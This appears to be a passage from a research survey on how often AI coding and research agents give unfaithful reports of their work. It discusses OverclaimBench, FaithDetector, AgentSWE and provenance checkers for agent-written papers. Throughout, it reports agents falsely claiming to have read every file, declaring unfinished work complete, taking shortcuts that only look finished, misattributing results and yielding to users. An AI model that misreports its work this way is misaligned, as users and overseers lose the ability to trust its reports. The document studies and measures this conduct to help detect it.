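To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where possible. They couldn't use the admitted cases for this because they had selected those for containing an unfaithful claim. After they excluded unsuitable reports, 435 remained. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool results, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

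These figures cover everything from a harmless miscount to a fix that never reached production, so they don't mean that 37% of the reports would have led to a bad decision. The sample comes from developers who adopted agents early and agreed to public logging, and it may be missing sessions whose work the developer abandoned. Yang and colleagues also left some claims unresolved and may have overlooked others. They present the result as a description of the sampled reports, not of coding agents in general.

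A much narrower test found fewer problems. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories, each with a correct solution and a shortcut that only makes the job look finished. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agent setups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. These tasks were short, and the test looked for only one kind of false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading reports were common in long file reviews. The rate of false or misleading reports evidently depends heavily on the task and on what the researchers count.

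*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger but less direct source of evidence. It draws on 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, including sessions from SWE-chat. Some developers used agents in a code editor and others from the command line. GPT-5.4 searched the conversations for problems that a developer had objected to or corrected. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of its findings because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118 problems. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

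Inaccurate reporting by the agent played a part in 22.58% of the problems. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding the request (26.95%) were more common. The share involving inaccurate reporting was higher in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%).

The 22.58% is a share of visible problems, while Yang and colleagues' 37.24% is a share of reports, so the two numbers don't conflict. Tang and colleagues count a false claim only if a developer objected in the conversation. Their figures therefore leave out false claims that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without objecting.

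One conversation in their collection resembles the charity's audit. A developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item, and to confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documents and code and run executable checks, and that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address (a computer's network address) and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column. The agent's verification report was detailed, but no item in it established that a user could perform this basic action.

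Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting became a larger share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of problems per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The trend was also not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions, where inaccurate reporting is more common, made up more of the data in later months, which could account for some of the increase.

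### What happens after a user objects

Yang and colleagues measured the effort that follows a disputed claim by tracing 286 cases from the first report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. On average, a case took 4.3 user turns, about 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the average. The median case took three user turns and 5.57 minutes, while the longest tenth took more than half an hour. These times exclude the time the agent spent waiting for the user, so they leave out most of the user's own work.

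Even a small correction can take several steps, as it did with the miscounted task files. The agent had written the wrong total in both its report and the project's notes. After the user asked how six tasks had become 14, the agent recounted them and corrected the notes. That correction then needed a pull request to reach the main code. If the agent had corrected only its reply to the user, a later session could have read the wrong number in the notes.

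After uploading its changes to the wrong repository, the agent still had to get them into the pull request. It first uploaded them again under the expected branch name, which changed nothing. Eventually it found the contributor's fork, uploaded the changes there and confirmed that the pull request contained them. The agent would have had to do some of this work even if its first report had been accurate, so the follow-up figures don't isolate the effect of the false claim. But an accurate report would have spared the user from having to discover the problem.

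The users were also often annoyed. Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of 849 user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% after leaving out each user's first objection. Some of that annoyance was probably about the broken software. The complaints were often useful, too. One user reported that the program still failed after they rebuilt it and tried a new checkpoint (a saved state of the work), which gave the agent a specific case to test next.

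### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues' detector, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It receives a complete report and the preceding transcript, without any later complaints or corrections. It identifies the claims in the report, checks them against the transcript using the four categories as a guide, and returns a verdict on each with evidence and reasons.

The researchers compared it with simply asking the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the same report and transcript but had no categories or required answer format. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports and used the researchers' own verdicts as the correct answers.

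Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A method could get perfect recall by flagging everything, but its precision would be poor. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. The researchers calculated one F1 score for unfaithful claims and another for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, so it gives both groups equal weight even though most of the claims were faithful.

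| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector flagged 421 of those and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain request flagged 289 and raised 78. Someone relying on the plain request would have missed 195 unfaithful claims, about three times as many as with FaithDetector.

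In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load automatically as the user scrolls. The code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector found the mismatch, but the plain request turned up no clear unfaithful claims in the summary.

The result fits earlier evidence that models find more when given specific questions, but it doesn't prove that the four categories caused the improvement. FaithDetector also had to extract and judge each claim. The plain request let the model stop after mentioning a few, and the researchers counted every claim it didn't mention as one it had passed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two whole procedures and didn't test the categories separately. Their annotations may also share some of the detector's errors.

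FaithDetector sometimes flags sound inferences. In one case, an agent ran npm, a tool that installs software packages, and reported that this had created a file listing the exact package versions. The transcript showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded. Npm normally creates this file, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed. An agent that had to resolve every such flag would run many pointless checks.

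Sauron tends to err by interpreting criteria too strictly. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of its disagreements with human graders on 2,586 criteria. In 48 of them, Sauron had interpreted the criterion more strictly than the graders had. Only three concerned what the evidence showed.

Sanayei and colleagues also tested which parts of the process matter most. Sauron's F1 score on a smaller set of criteria was 0.96. It fell by 0.15 without access to the transcript, but by only 0.03 without the separate check of each claim. Removing that check also cut the cost by 40%. Access to the transcript therefore mattered more than the separate check, at least with a strong model and on simulated personal-assistant tasks.

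The transcript alone is not always enough to find a fault. In another test, the researchers planted faults in runs and compared each faulty run with a clean version. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Two other grading systems, given the full transcript, flagged 74% and 84% of the faulty runs. They did worst when the agent's claims disagreed with the final state of the files or data, flagging the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron could also read the final state and compare it with the transcript. The researchers built Sauron and planted the faults themselves, so it could do worse on ordinary mistakes.

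The wording of a report can also sway a grader. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations in which the database established whether the agent had completed the task. Five models acted as judges, with several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real success. The judges gave higher completion scores to conversations with confident closing phrases, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Newer judges may do better, since those tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much older than the model behind FaithDetector. The result is still a good reason to make a checker cite a record for each verdict.

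Other tools leave the judgment to a person. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), for example, turns a transcript into a graph that connects claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. Researchers have also begun to trace the numbers in papers written by agents, as in *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

### Would the author have noticed?

These results don't show how often an agent would find the errors in its own report without help. Yang and colleagues began with claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. By then, the user had told the agent which claim to examine and had often supplied new evidence, such as an error message. The method also favours mistakes that users can easily see. Users are more likely to complain about a button that doesn't work than about a plausible but unproved technical explanation, so the proportions of the four categories could be different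 among errors that nobody noticed.

An admission is also weak evidence by itself, because some agents agree with users too readily. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* tested agents with users who insisted on something the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by checking each admitted error against the records before classifying it.

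Tang and colleagues recorded who fixed the problems in their collection, but they could see a resolution in only 1,504 of the 16,118 cases. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The second figure probably understates self-correction, because the collection includes only problems that a developer raised and so usually leaves out mistakes that an agent corrected before anybody complained.

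Agents corrected themselves more often when a tool exposed the mistake. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved cases that involved a badly formed command or a similar operating error, where the command line usually returns an error immediately. A false statement in a final report produces no error message, and the agent normally stops working once it has written the report.

FaithDetector is a separate model run with its own instructions, so it doesn't fill this gap. Tang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they annotated from SWE-chat, so the OpenAI model behind FaithDetector was probably judging mostly Claude's reports. The results show that a model can find many reporting errors when it receives the transcript and a method for checking it, but they don't show that the agent that wrote the report would find as many at the end of its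 own session.

Yang and colleagues suggest running a detector before the user receives the report and sending any discrepancies back to the agent. They have not tested whether this would improve reports, or how much time the false alarms would waste.

### Writing a report that can be checked

An agent can make the comparison easier by putting the necessary details in its report. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success specify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and anything still unverified. An accurate report on the OpenCode plugin would have included the 19-millisecond start with a simulated client and the fact that nobody had yet tried the plugin in OpenCode itself.

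The charity's agent could have written: "I added the yearly export. My six new tests passed, but I changed the rounding afterwards and have not run them again. I have not run the other 140 tests. The refund tests use only donations refunded in full." The agent could write the last sentence without knowing that partial refunds cause a problem. A staff member who knows that the charity sometimes refunds part of a donation would then have a reason to ask about those cases.

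## Whether the agent did the checking it says it did

Good questions don't help if the agent skips the work of answering them. Suppose the charity's staff member asks the agent to read all the code and list every way the application records a refund. The agent replies that it has read every file and found one way. If it opened only half the files, it may have missed the code that stores partial refunds, and the staff member can't tell from the reply.

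Yang and colleagues found that the most common fault in the overstated claims they classified was a missing part, but all of those cases began with a user's complaint. Smyth and colleagues measured the problem without relying on complaints. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, gives agents files to review, records which ones they read, and compares that record with what the agents report.

### How OverclaimBench works

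The suite has five tasks. In each one, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them |
| Review of a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
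| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan for a software team's next period of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

For the eight commercial models in the study, all the files in a task fit in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The proof review would fill 76% of the smallest of these contexts, and the other tasks would fill at most 27%, so lack of room can't explain why these models skipped files. It might explain some of the results for the four open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, because Smyth and colleagues couldn't rule out context limits there.

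The commercial models ran in their developers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex. The neutral instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to mention what it had left out.

To measure coverage, the researchers first found the lines of text that appear in only one file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result, even if a search returned only that line. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job for the first, also counted, but seeing only a file's name did not. A program made this comparison from the transcript, without relying on a model's judgement.

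Claude Opus 4.8 classified the reports using each agent's final message, its saved report, and a list of the files it had and hadn't touched. Each report on an incomplete review was classified as admitting the gap, omitting it, or falsely claiming full coverage. Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and false claims as misleading. They ran the classification eight times on each of the 774 incomplete reviews, and all eight results matched for 705 of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made an explicit false claim or only omitted the gap, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reports.

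### What the agents read and what they reported

The researchers ran each of the twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the remaining 1,140 runs.

Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and another 27.5% did not mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading in total. The kind of misleading review varied widely between models, as the results for four of them show, with 100 runs each.

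| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Claude Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but when it missed some, it usually claimed to have covered them all. Grok-4.6 rarely made that false claim, but it mostly failed to mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports, but its reports were still misleading for more than half of its incomplete reviews.

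Some agents falsely claimed to have read everything. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". The only planted defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it had not opened.

A report can also mislead with true statements. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent had read all or part of only 136 modules.

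Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. A reader therefore can't assume that an agent that says "I read everything" has read even most of the material.

### How many defects the false claims hid

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that skipped some files and didn't mention it in their reports missed 42.0%.

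The agents that admitted gaps had the highest miss rate, 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to find. The figure of 1.8 also combines all five tasks, so some of that difference may come from the tasks rather than from how much the agents read. Admitting a gap doesn't improve the review, but it gives the user a reason not to treat a lack of findings as a good sign.

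The link between reading and finding defects is much clearer. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when it had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when it hadn't.

Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs and found all three defects, but it reported reading all the proofs after seeing only 57% of the lines. The scoring accepts that report, so the published rates leave out some exaggeration.

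Even an agent that reads the right line may not check it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the faulty proofs on its own and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, replacing the weak condition with the one the standard argument uses. It didn't mention the change, and the corrected step had no error to report. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none.

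Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was there. This is their interpretation of the reports, and the model may have failed for other reasons. In either case, a log of opened files would have shown a completed review.

### When skipping files is sensible

A good reviewer doesn't always read everything. Someone looking for security problems in a billing service may reasonably search for the code that handles card numbers and spend little time on the rest. If OverclaimBench simply penalised selective reading, its results would reflect the researchers' preferences more than the agents' honesty.

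The scoring allows for this in part by accepting one line as evidence that the agent touched a file. An agent can search widely, read only the promising files in full, and still get credit for every file its searches reached. It can also skip any number of files without being misleading, provided it says so. In another release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the other 120 or so for specific problems. It had touched 167 of the 221 files, and the judge classified the report as an admission.

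The objection is stronger against reports that only failed to mention a gap. In one security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra listed the parts of the service it had covered and never claimed to have read every file. It had left 25 files unopened but had read all four files with planted defects. Some users would consider that list an adequate description of the review. Readers who reject this category can exclude it and count only the 52.8% of incomplete reviews in which the agent made an explicit false claim.

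The choice of tasks limits the results more seriously. Smyth and colleagues designed large collections with related evidence spread across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. The rates come from five demanding reviews, so they can't be applied to everything an agent does.

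For the charity, the useful part of the method is comparing a list of files with the transcript. The staff member could ask the agent which files it hadn't opened and why. A harness could list the unopened files from the transcript without relying on the agent, but the agent would still have to judge which of them might deal with refunds.

### Sharing the reading among subagents

If agents skip files because the job is long, dividing it up might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with three Claude models and three GPT models. They told the agent in half the runs to use subagents for substantial parts of the review and combine the findings itself, and in the other half to do all the work alone. The files and the rest of the instructions stayed the same.

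| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Share of planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Runs that falsely claimed full coverage | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, all six models read more and found more defects. Claude Opus 5 went from reporting 69.7% of the planted defects to 95.7%.

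A user would receive fewer misleading reports overall, but would be less likely to get a warning when the agents had missed something. The percentages imply that misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because fewer reviews were incomplete. The number of agents that admitted a gap fell proportionally more, from 66 to 12.

Most of that change came from the Claude models. When they worked alone and left a review incomplete, they always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. With subagents, they did neither in 18 of their 85 incomplete reviews, leaving the gap unmentioned. The GPT models were misleading in nearly all of their incomplete reviews, with or without subagents.

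One possible reason is that the main agent relies on its subagents' accounts of what they read. Anthropic has acknowledged, as Smyth and colleagues point out, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment didn't test this explanation. In one of the better runs from the main study, Claude Fable 5 divided the payments service among six subagents and then checked their most serious findings against the code. The agents read every line, and the final report included all four defects.

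### Claims that a product is finished

Missing work is easy to measure in file reviews because the researchers know exactly what the agent should have read. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a less clearly defined job, in which a coding agent builds or improves another agent to meet a customer's written requirements. The builder can test its work on a few sample cases, and the researchers then test the result on cases the builder hasn't seen.

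The researchers examined 61 final reports from builders that had created an agent from scratch or tried to raise an existing agent's score. They compared each report with the builder's actions, the delivered files, and the feedback from the sample cases. AI systems proposed the verdicts, and the researchers reviewed them.

Of the 61 reports, 40 described the work as complete, and nine of these conflicted with the records. The other 21 described partial completion or failure, and none of them conflicted with the records.

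The most common problem among the builders that started from scratch was that they checked something other than the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program for repairing code produced the required reports on both sample cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The charity's agent made the same mistake when it changed the rounding after its last test.

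Other builders had the right results but misreported them. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was validated and that all the agent's citations led to real sources. One round earlier, the feedback had scored both sample cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own notes showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks that had got worse.

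The difference between the two groups of reports is useful but less striking than it first appears. Reports that admit failure make fewer claims that the records could contradict. There are also only 21 of them, and even if one in ten such reports were false in general, a sample of that size would contain no false ones about one time in nine.

The other 31 claims of completion may also have described products that didn't work. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as false just because the product later failed on unseen cases, and the agents that builders created from scratch averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on those cases.

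The agents that the builders delivered also misreported outcomes. In another group of tasks, builders added features to existing agents, and 33 runs produced an agent that the researchers could test. In 13 of these runs, the agent reported outcomes that its own records contradicted. One agent said it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but its records showed that it had never applied the change to the local copy, where a file was still missing.

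Telling the builder to check more had little measurable effect on the agent it built. Wang and colleagues asked one builder to write extra test cases and run its agent on them from start to finish. With three builds under each condition, the average score for translating scientific PDFs rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which was within the normal variation between builds. The score for making slides barely changed.

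### What developers report about their own models

AI developers have also begun to look for false claims of completion, and they publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

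According to a company blog's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work fell to 4.6%, from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Digital Applied, 2026). Any such improvement doesn't carry over to every kind of report, since Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench.

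Records of real use supplement such tests. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same card, describes how Anthropic examined 886 sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Broader honesty scores can't replace a measure of whether agents' claims to have completed work are true. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. OverclaimBench includes no such instructions, so a model could improve on one test and get worse on the other.

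Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that this model achieved the company's best results so far on a broad audit of behaviour. The company has also extended its tests to longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are a good test of reporting because the only accurate final report is that the agent couldn't do the job. But an agent that passes them may still misreport its work on possible tasks. OpenAI had already trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, where every task was possible.

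## Tracing numbers and claims in research papers that agents write

Most of the work reports described so far fit on a page, but a research paper contains far more to check. *Beyond fabrication* counts 14,577 numerical claims in 99 papers that agents wrote, or about 147 per paper. Readers rarely see the code or logs behind such papers.

### What consistency means in a research paper

The numbers in a paper should at least be consistent with each other. For example, a result in the abstract should match the same result in the text and tables. Software can check this consistency without any record of the experiments. A tool called statcheck recalculates significance values in psychology papers from the other statistics in the same paper. According to *Beyond fabrication*, statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers its developers examined, so the problem is older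 than AI agents.

A paper's numbers can agree throughout and still be wrong about where they came from. For example, an agent might report the result of one run as the average of three and repeat it in the abstract, text and tables. Each number therefore also needs a traceable link to the run or file that produced it, and that run must have used the model, data and measure that the paper names.

The method a paper describes must also be the one its code runs. *Beyond fabrication* mentions a paper that described a model term the final simulation never applied. Rerunning that simulation could reproduce the paper's numbers without exposing the mistake.

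An agent that corrects a claim also has to correct every statement that depends on it. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that developed a way for language models to generate several words at once while reusing stored calculations. The agent deleted an efficiency figure for a competing method after recognising that it had never measured that figure. But in its conclusion, the agent still called its own method "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders", a ranking that needed the deleted figure.

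People make this mistake too. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked nine agents to write 15 papers each. The results table shows that three of the agents wrote papers that passed an integrity check, but a later passage says that only GPT-5.6 Sol did. Some of the text also refers to 105 papers instead of 135. A total of 105 would be right for seven agents, so the researchers probably added two agents and didn't update every passage.

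### Wrong sources and missing sources

The papers in *Beyond fabrication* come from this benchmark. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran experiments, and wrote the follow-up.

GPT-6 Astra judged the results. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 cases the paper and code didn't match, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. A paper could have several faults. The pass rate also depends on the judge. When *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, 12 passed, compared with six under the original judge.

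A number that contradicts the evidence might be invented, or it might be a real result in the wrong place. To find out which was more common, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears in the files, but only for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
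| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had accepted, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper gave its proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline it was compared with. Another reported a standard deviation, a measure of spread, as the size of an error. Others presented the result of a single run as an average.

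The two labellers were on the research team, but neither saw the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. *Beyond fabrication* concludes that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution, in which an agent does the work and records real results but attaches some of them to the wrong thing.

The labels don't fully support that conclusion, because an invented number can also appear in the files by chance. When the researchers made real claims wrong by adding 7 to the last digit, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the files contained that value only as the duration of a step in seconds. This could be a mix-up or a coincidence. The labels show that unsupported numbers usually appear somewhere in the agent's files, but not how many the agent made up.

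### Checking where a number came from

Searching the files for a number is a poor test if 88% of deliberately wrong values match something in them. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* therefore compares words as well as values, using fixed rules and no language model. It collects the words around each number in the paper or, for a number in a table, the words in the row label, column header and caption.

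The checker then finds every entry in the machine-written result files that rounds to the reported value. It excludes the paper, the notes and the code, since the agent wrote those itself. It also sets aside bulk data such as long lists of raw values. For each remaining match, it calculates a score:

score = shared words / (√all words × √claim words)

"All words" is the number of different words in the claim's context and the file entry combined, and "claim words" counts only those in the claim's context. Suppose the context has nine different words. A file entry with four words, three of them shared, scores 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. An entry with five words, one of them shared, scores 1 / (√13 × √9), or about 0.09. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

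A high score can still be luck if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore repeats the calculation for ten nearby values. For a reported 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than all ten.

Two numbers from the labelled papers show the difference between a search and a provenance check.

| | An entropy of 0.8749 bits | An encoder's result of 0.1000 |
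|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the files | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | An entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487 | A setting in a training configuration |
| Score of the best match | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Search for the value | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Provenance check | Certifies it | Does not certify it |
| Human label | Traceable | Wrong source |

The search accepts 0.1000 because the value appears 24 times. The provenance check finds that even the best match is barely related to the sentence in the paper, although that match scores 0.11, just below the threshold.

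Across the labelled samples, the search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The provenance check certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers that the researchers set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. When the results were weighted to represent all the numbers in those papers, precision was 95% but recall was 34%, so the check missed about two thirds of the traceable numbers.

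### What an uncertified number means

With recall that low, most of the numbers the checker fails to certify are still traceable. People found the right source for 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers in the final test and for 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. Someone who treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, it found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and so had many unrelated words. For six, nearby values matched equally well, as can happen in a dense grid of similar results. For the other 18, an unrelated entry scored higher than the right one.

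The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, but only 14% in those by Claude Opus 5.5. Numbers that it didn't certify may still be correct. The checker recognised traceable numbers about equally well across agents, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in how easy the papers are to trace. But the figure for Astra comes from only four papers, because the checker couldn't process many of the others due to their very large result files.

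A language model can recover some of the missed numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. On claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. *Beyond fabrication* recommends using the fixed rules to certify numbers where possible and a model to sort the rest for a person to review.

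It also suggests preventing many of these errors by inserting values into the paper directly from the result files, so that the agent doesn't retype them. Neither measure can fix a badly designed experiment, since a traceable number can still come from a flawed test.

### Three ways to audit a whole paper

Three other systems check more than numbers. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, which reads and runs the code behind a paper. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) presents a system of the same name, which ends with a reviewer that has not seen the earlier conversation. RIDAR can audit an agent's work while it is in progress or after it finishes. Only some of the results for these systems come from tests against errors that people had labelled.

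| System | What it compares | Test against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | The paper, the code, and new runs of the experiments | Yes, for each repository |
| ARIS | The paper, the code, and saved results | No |
| RIDAR, after the work | The transcript and the agent's claims | Yes, for each violation |
| RIDAR, during the work | The same, as the transcript grows | No, RIDAR counted the remaining violations itself |

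ReAgent first extracts each claim, along with the component, data, settings and result it mentions, then finds the corresponding code. It checks the claimed method by reading the code and the claimed result by running the experiments. It is allowed to fix small problems, such as a wrong file path, but not to change the method, because that would make it a different experiment.

The test used papers from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI models. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories but excluded 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. They audited the other 96 by hand, with Claude models suggesting problems for three of the researchers to verify. In 28 repositories, they found a mismatch with the paper or a related fault, such as test answers leaking into training.

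Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of these had faults that only reading the code could reveal. ReAgent found seven of the eight. In one example from the study, a paper credited one statistical technique with reducing prediction error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique, so a reader who trusted the paper would have adopted the wrong one.

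ReAgent was right about both the code and the results for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for OpenAI's Codex using the same model. It was right about the code for 78% and about the results for 91%. When judging the code, it flagged 23 of the 28 faulty repositories but, based on the published percentages, also flagged 16 sound ones. The labels apply to whole repositories, so ReAgent could get credit for flagging the wrong problem in a faulty one.

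Like the provenance checker, ReAgent distinguishes a failed check from a false claim. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained 30.66. The scores differed because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the process. It classified the result as "blocked" instead of reporting a contradiction.

ARIS runs audits as part of researching and writing a paper. One audit inspects the evaluation code for problems such as answers that a model generated or scores that no output file supports. The next lists each claim with its evidence and marks it as supported, partly supported or invalidated. A claim can't be marked as fully supported while a serious problem from the first audit remains.

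In the last stage, ARIS opens a new session with a reviewer, preferably from a different model family. The reviewer compares the numbers in the paper with the list of claims and the raw result and settings files. The agent that did the research gives the reviewer only the file locations and the purpose of the review, with no summary of the work. The reviewer looks for mismatched numbers, wrong settings, and arithmetic errors, and checks whether the paper reports only the best of several runs.

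The evidence for ARIS is one documented overnight run. In about eight hours, ARIS completed four rounds of review, launched more than 20 experiments, and removed some unsupported claims. Its own reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 7.5 out of 10. Nobody checked how many errors the reviewer had missed or how many of its objections were wrong, and Yang, Li and Li leave a controlled comparison for future work.

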